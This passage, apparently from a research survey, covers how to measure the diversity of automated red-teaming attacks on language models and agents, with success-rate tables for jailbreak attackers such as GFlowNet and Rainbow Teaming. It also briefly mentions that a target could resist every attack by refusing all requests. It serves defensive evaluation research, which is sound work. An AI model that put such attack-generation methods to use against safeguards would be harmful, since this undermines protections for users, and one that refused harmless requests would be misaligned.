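In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) count distinct tool-use paths, the sequences of tools that an agent would call in each test case. Their method produced an average of 28.4 distinct paths for each combination of agent and risk type, compared with 5.8 for a fixed benchmark. But their set had 1,920 test cases, and the benchmark had 429. When they randomly cut their set to 429, the average fell to 6.6.

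The test cases cover 64 combinations of agent and risk, so the full set has 30 for each combination and the reduced set has about 6.7. With so few, nearly every test case in the reduced set has its own path and the count can't go much higher, so comparisons at the full size are more useful. A simpler method that wrote each test case without seeing the earlier ones produced 15.6 distinct paths from 30 test cases. A language model identified these paths from the descriptions of the test cases, so the counts measure variety in the planned tests, not in what the agents did.

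### Testing diversity by its consequences

Developers often want varied attacks so that training on them protects the target against other attacks. Yun and colleagues measured this protection directly in the cross-tests described earlier.

Kwon and colleagues did the same with a small Qwen2.5 model as the target. They paired each attacker's prompts with a fixed refusal, added the same existing safety examples to every set, and trained a separate copy of the target on each set. They then sent 1,024 new prompts from each attacker to each copy and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average success rates.

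| Attacks from | Original target | Trained on GFlowNet prompts | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 prompts | Trained on Rainbow Teaming prompts | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

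PPO's attacks almost always failed against a target trained on any other attacker's prompts, while Stable-GFlowNet's still succeeded at least 22% of the time. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts also protected the target well against every attacker in the table.

Training on prompts that were more diverse by the text measures did not always give more protection. Jailbreak-R1's prompts had the highest embedding diversity (0.80) and the lowest Self-BLEU, and Rainbow Teaming's embedding diversity was almost as high (0.79). Yet training on either set gave less protection against Stable-GFlowNet than training on the GFlowNet attacker's very repetitive prompts. One possible reason is that the GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet attackers started from the same model and examples, so their attacks may have had more in common. Protection depends on both how varied the training prompts are and how well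 they match later attacks.

A developer can reduce this problem by also testing the target on attacks that none of the compared methods produced. Zhao and colleagues did so with three outside collections of attacks, and the target trained on their attacker's prompts resisted them best. Ding and colleagues used two outside collections and report that RedTopic's prompts increased refusals by an average of 25% compared with DiveR-CT's.

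A target can also resist attacks easily by refusing everything. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues mixed in two ordinary instructions for every refusal during training, and the targets lost little ability on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure needless refusals, so a full test would also include harmless requests that resemble attacks.

The test by consequence takes more work than the other measures because it requires access to the target's weights and a training run for each attacker. It also produces a result only after a campaign has finished, so testers need measures that take less work while attacks are accumulating.

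### What to report

Token entropy is useful as a warning sign during training. The GFlowNet attacker in Kwon and colleagues' experiment succeeded 94% of the time while writing prompts with a Self-BLEU of 0.98, so a tester watching only the success rate would have missed the repetition. Token entropy would probably have been low for such repetitive text. A sharp fall in token entropy is a reason to stop and examine the attacks, but the other measures are still needed when it stays level.

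A report also needs at least one measure of meaning and one of strategy. The tests with templates and topics show that measuring wording isn't enough, and ordinary embeddings failed the same tests. The strategy labels should cover whatever the tester wants to find. For agents, that includes the consequences of attacks, since two attacker models with the same variety of methods differed widely in the consequences they caused.

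Testers should measure diversity separately for all attacks and for successful attacks, and report the number of each. Zhao and colleagues measured only successful attacks. Their untrained attacker looked less varied by mean embedding distance (0.018) than one trained only for success (0.031). But the untrained attacker succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so its low value probably reflects how few successes there were to compare, and its failed attacks could have been highly varied.

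Comparisons of diversity should keep the number of attacks and the sampling temperature the same. Most of the apparent advantage in tool-use paths disappeared when Zhou and colleagues matched the number of test cases. If two attackers have different numbers of successes, the tester can draw random samples of equal size from each, repeat the draw many times and average the results. Hong and colleagues found that higher temperatures make the same attacker's output more varied. Kwon and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and Ding and colleagues at 0.7, so their diversity scores aren't comparable even where the formulas are similar.

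Every comparison should include the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, plain reinforcement learning reduced the attacker's coverage on all three targets, from 60% to 58%, from 69% to 58% and from 73% to 68%. Its QD-Score, which combines quality and diversity, still rose on all three because the remaining prompts were more harmful. Without the starting model's results, a reader would not know that training had narrowed the range of attacks.

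Each measure needs an interval that reflects variation between training runs. GFlowNet attacks on the target trained with Rainbow Teaming prompts succeeded 64.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points over three trials. A 95% interval from those trials would run from below 0% to above 100%, so the average barely helps predict the result of a fourth. Drawing more attacks from the same three attackers would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between trials.
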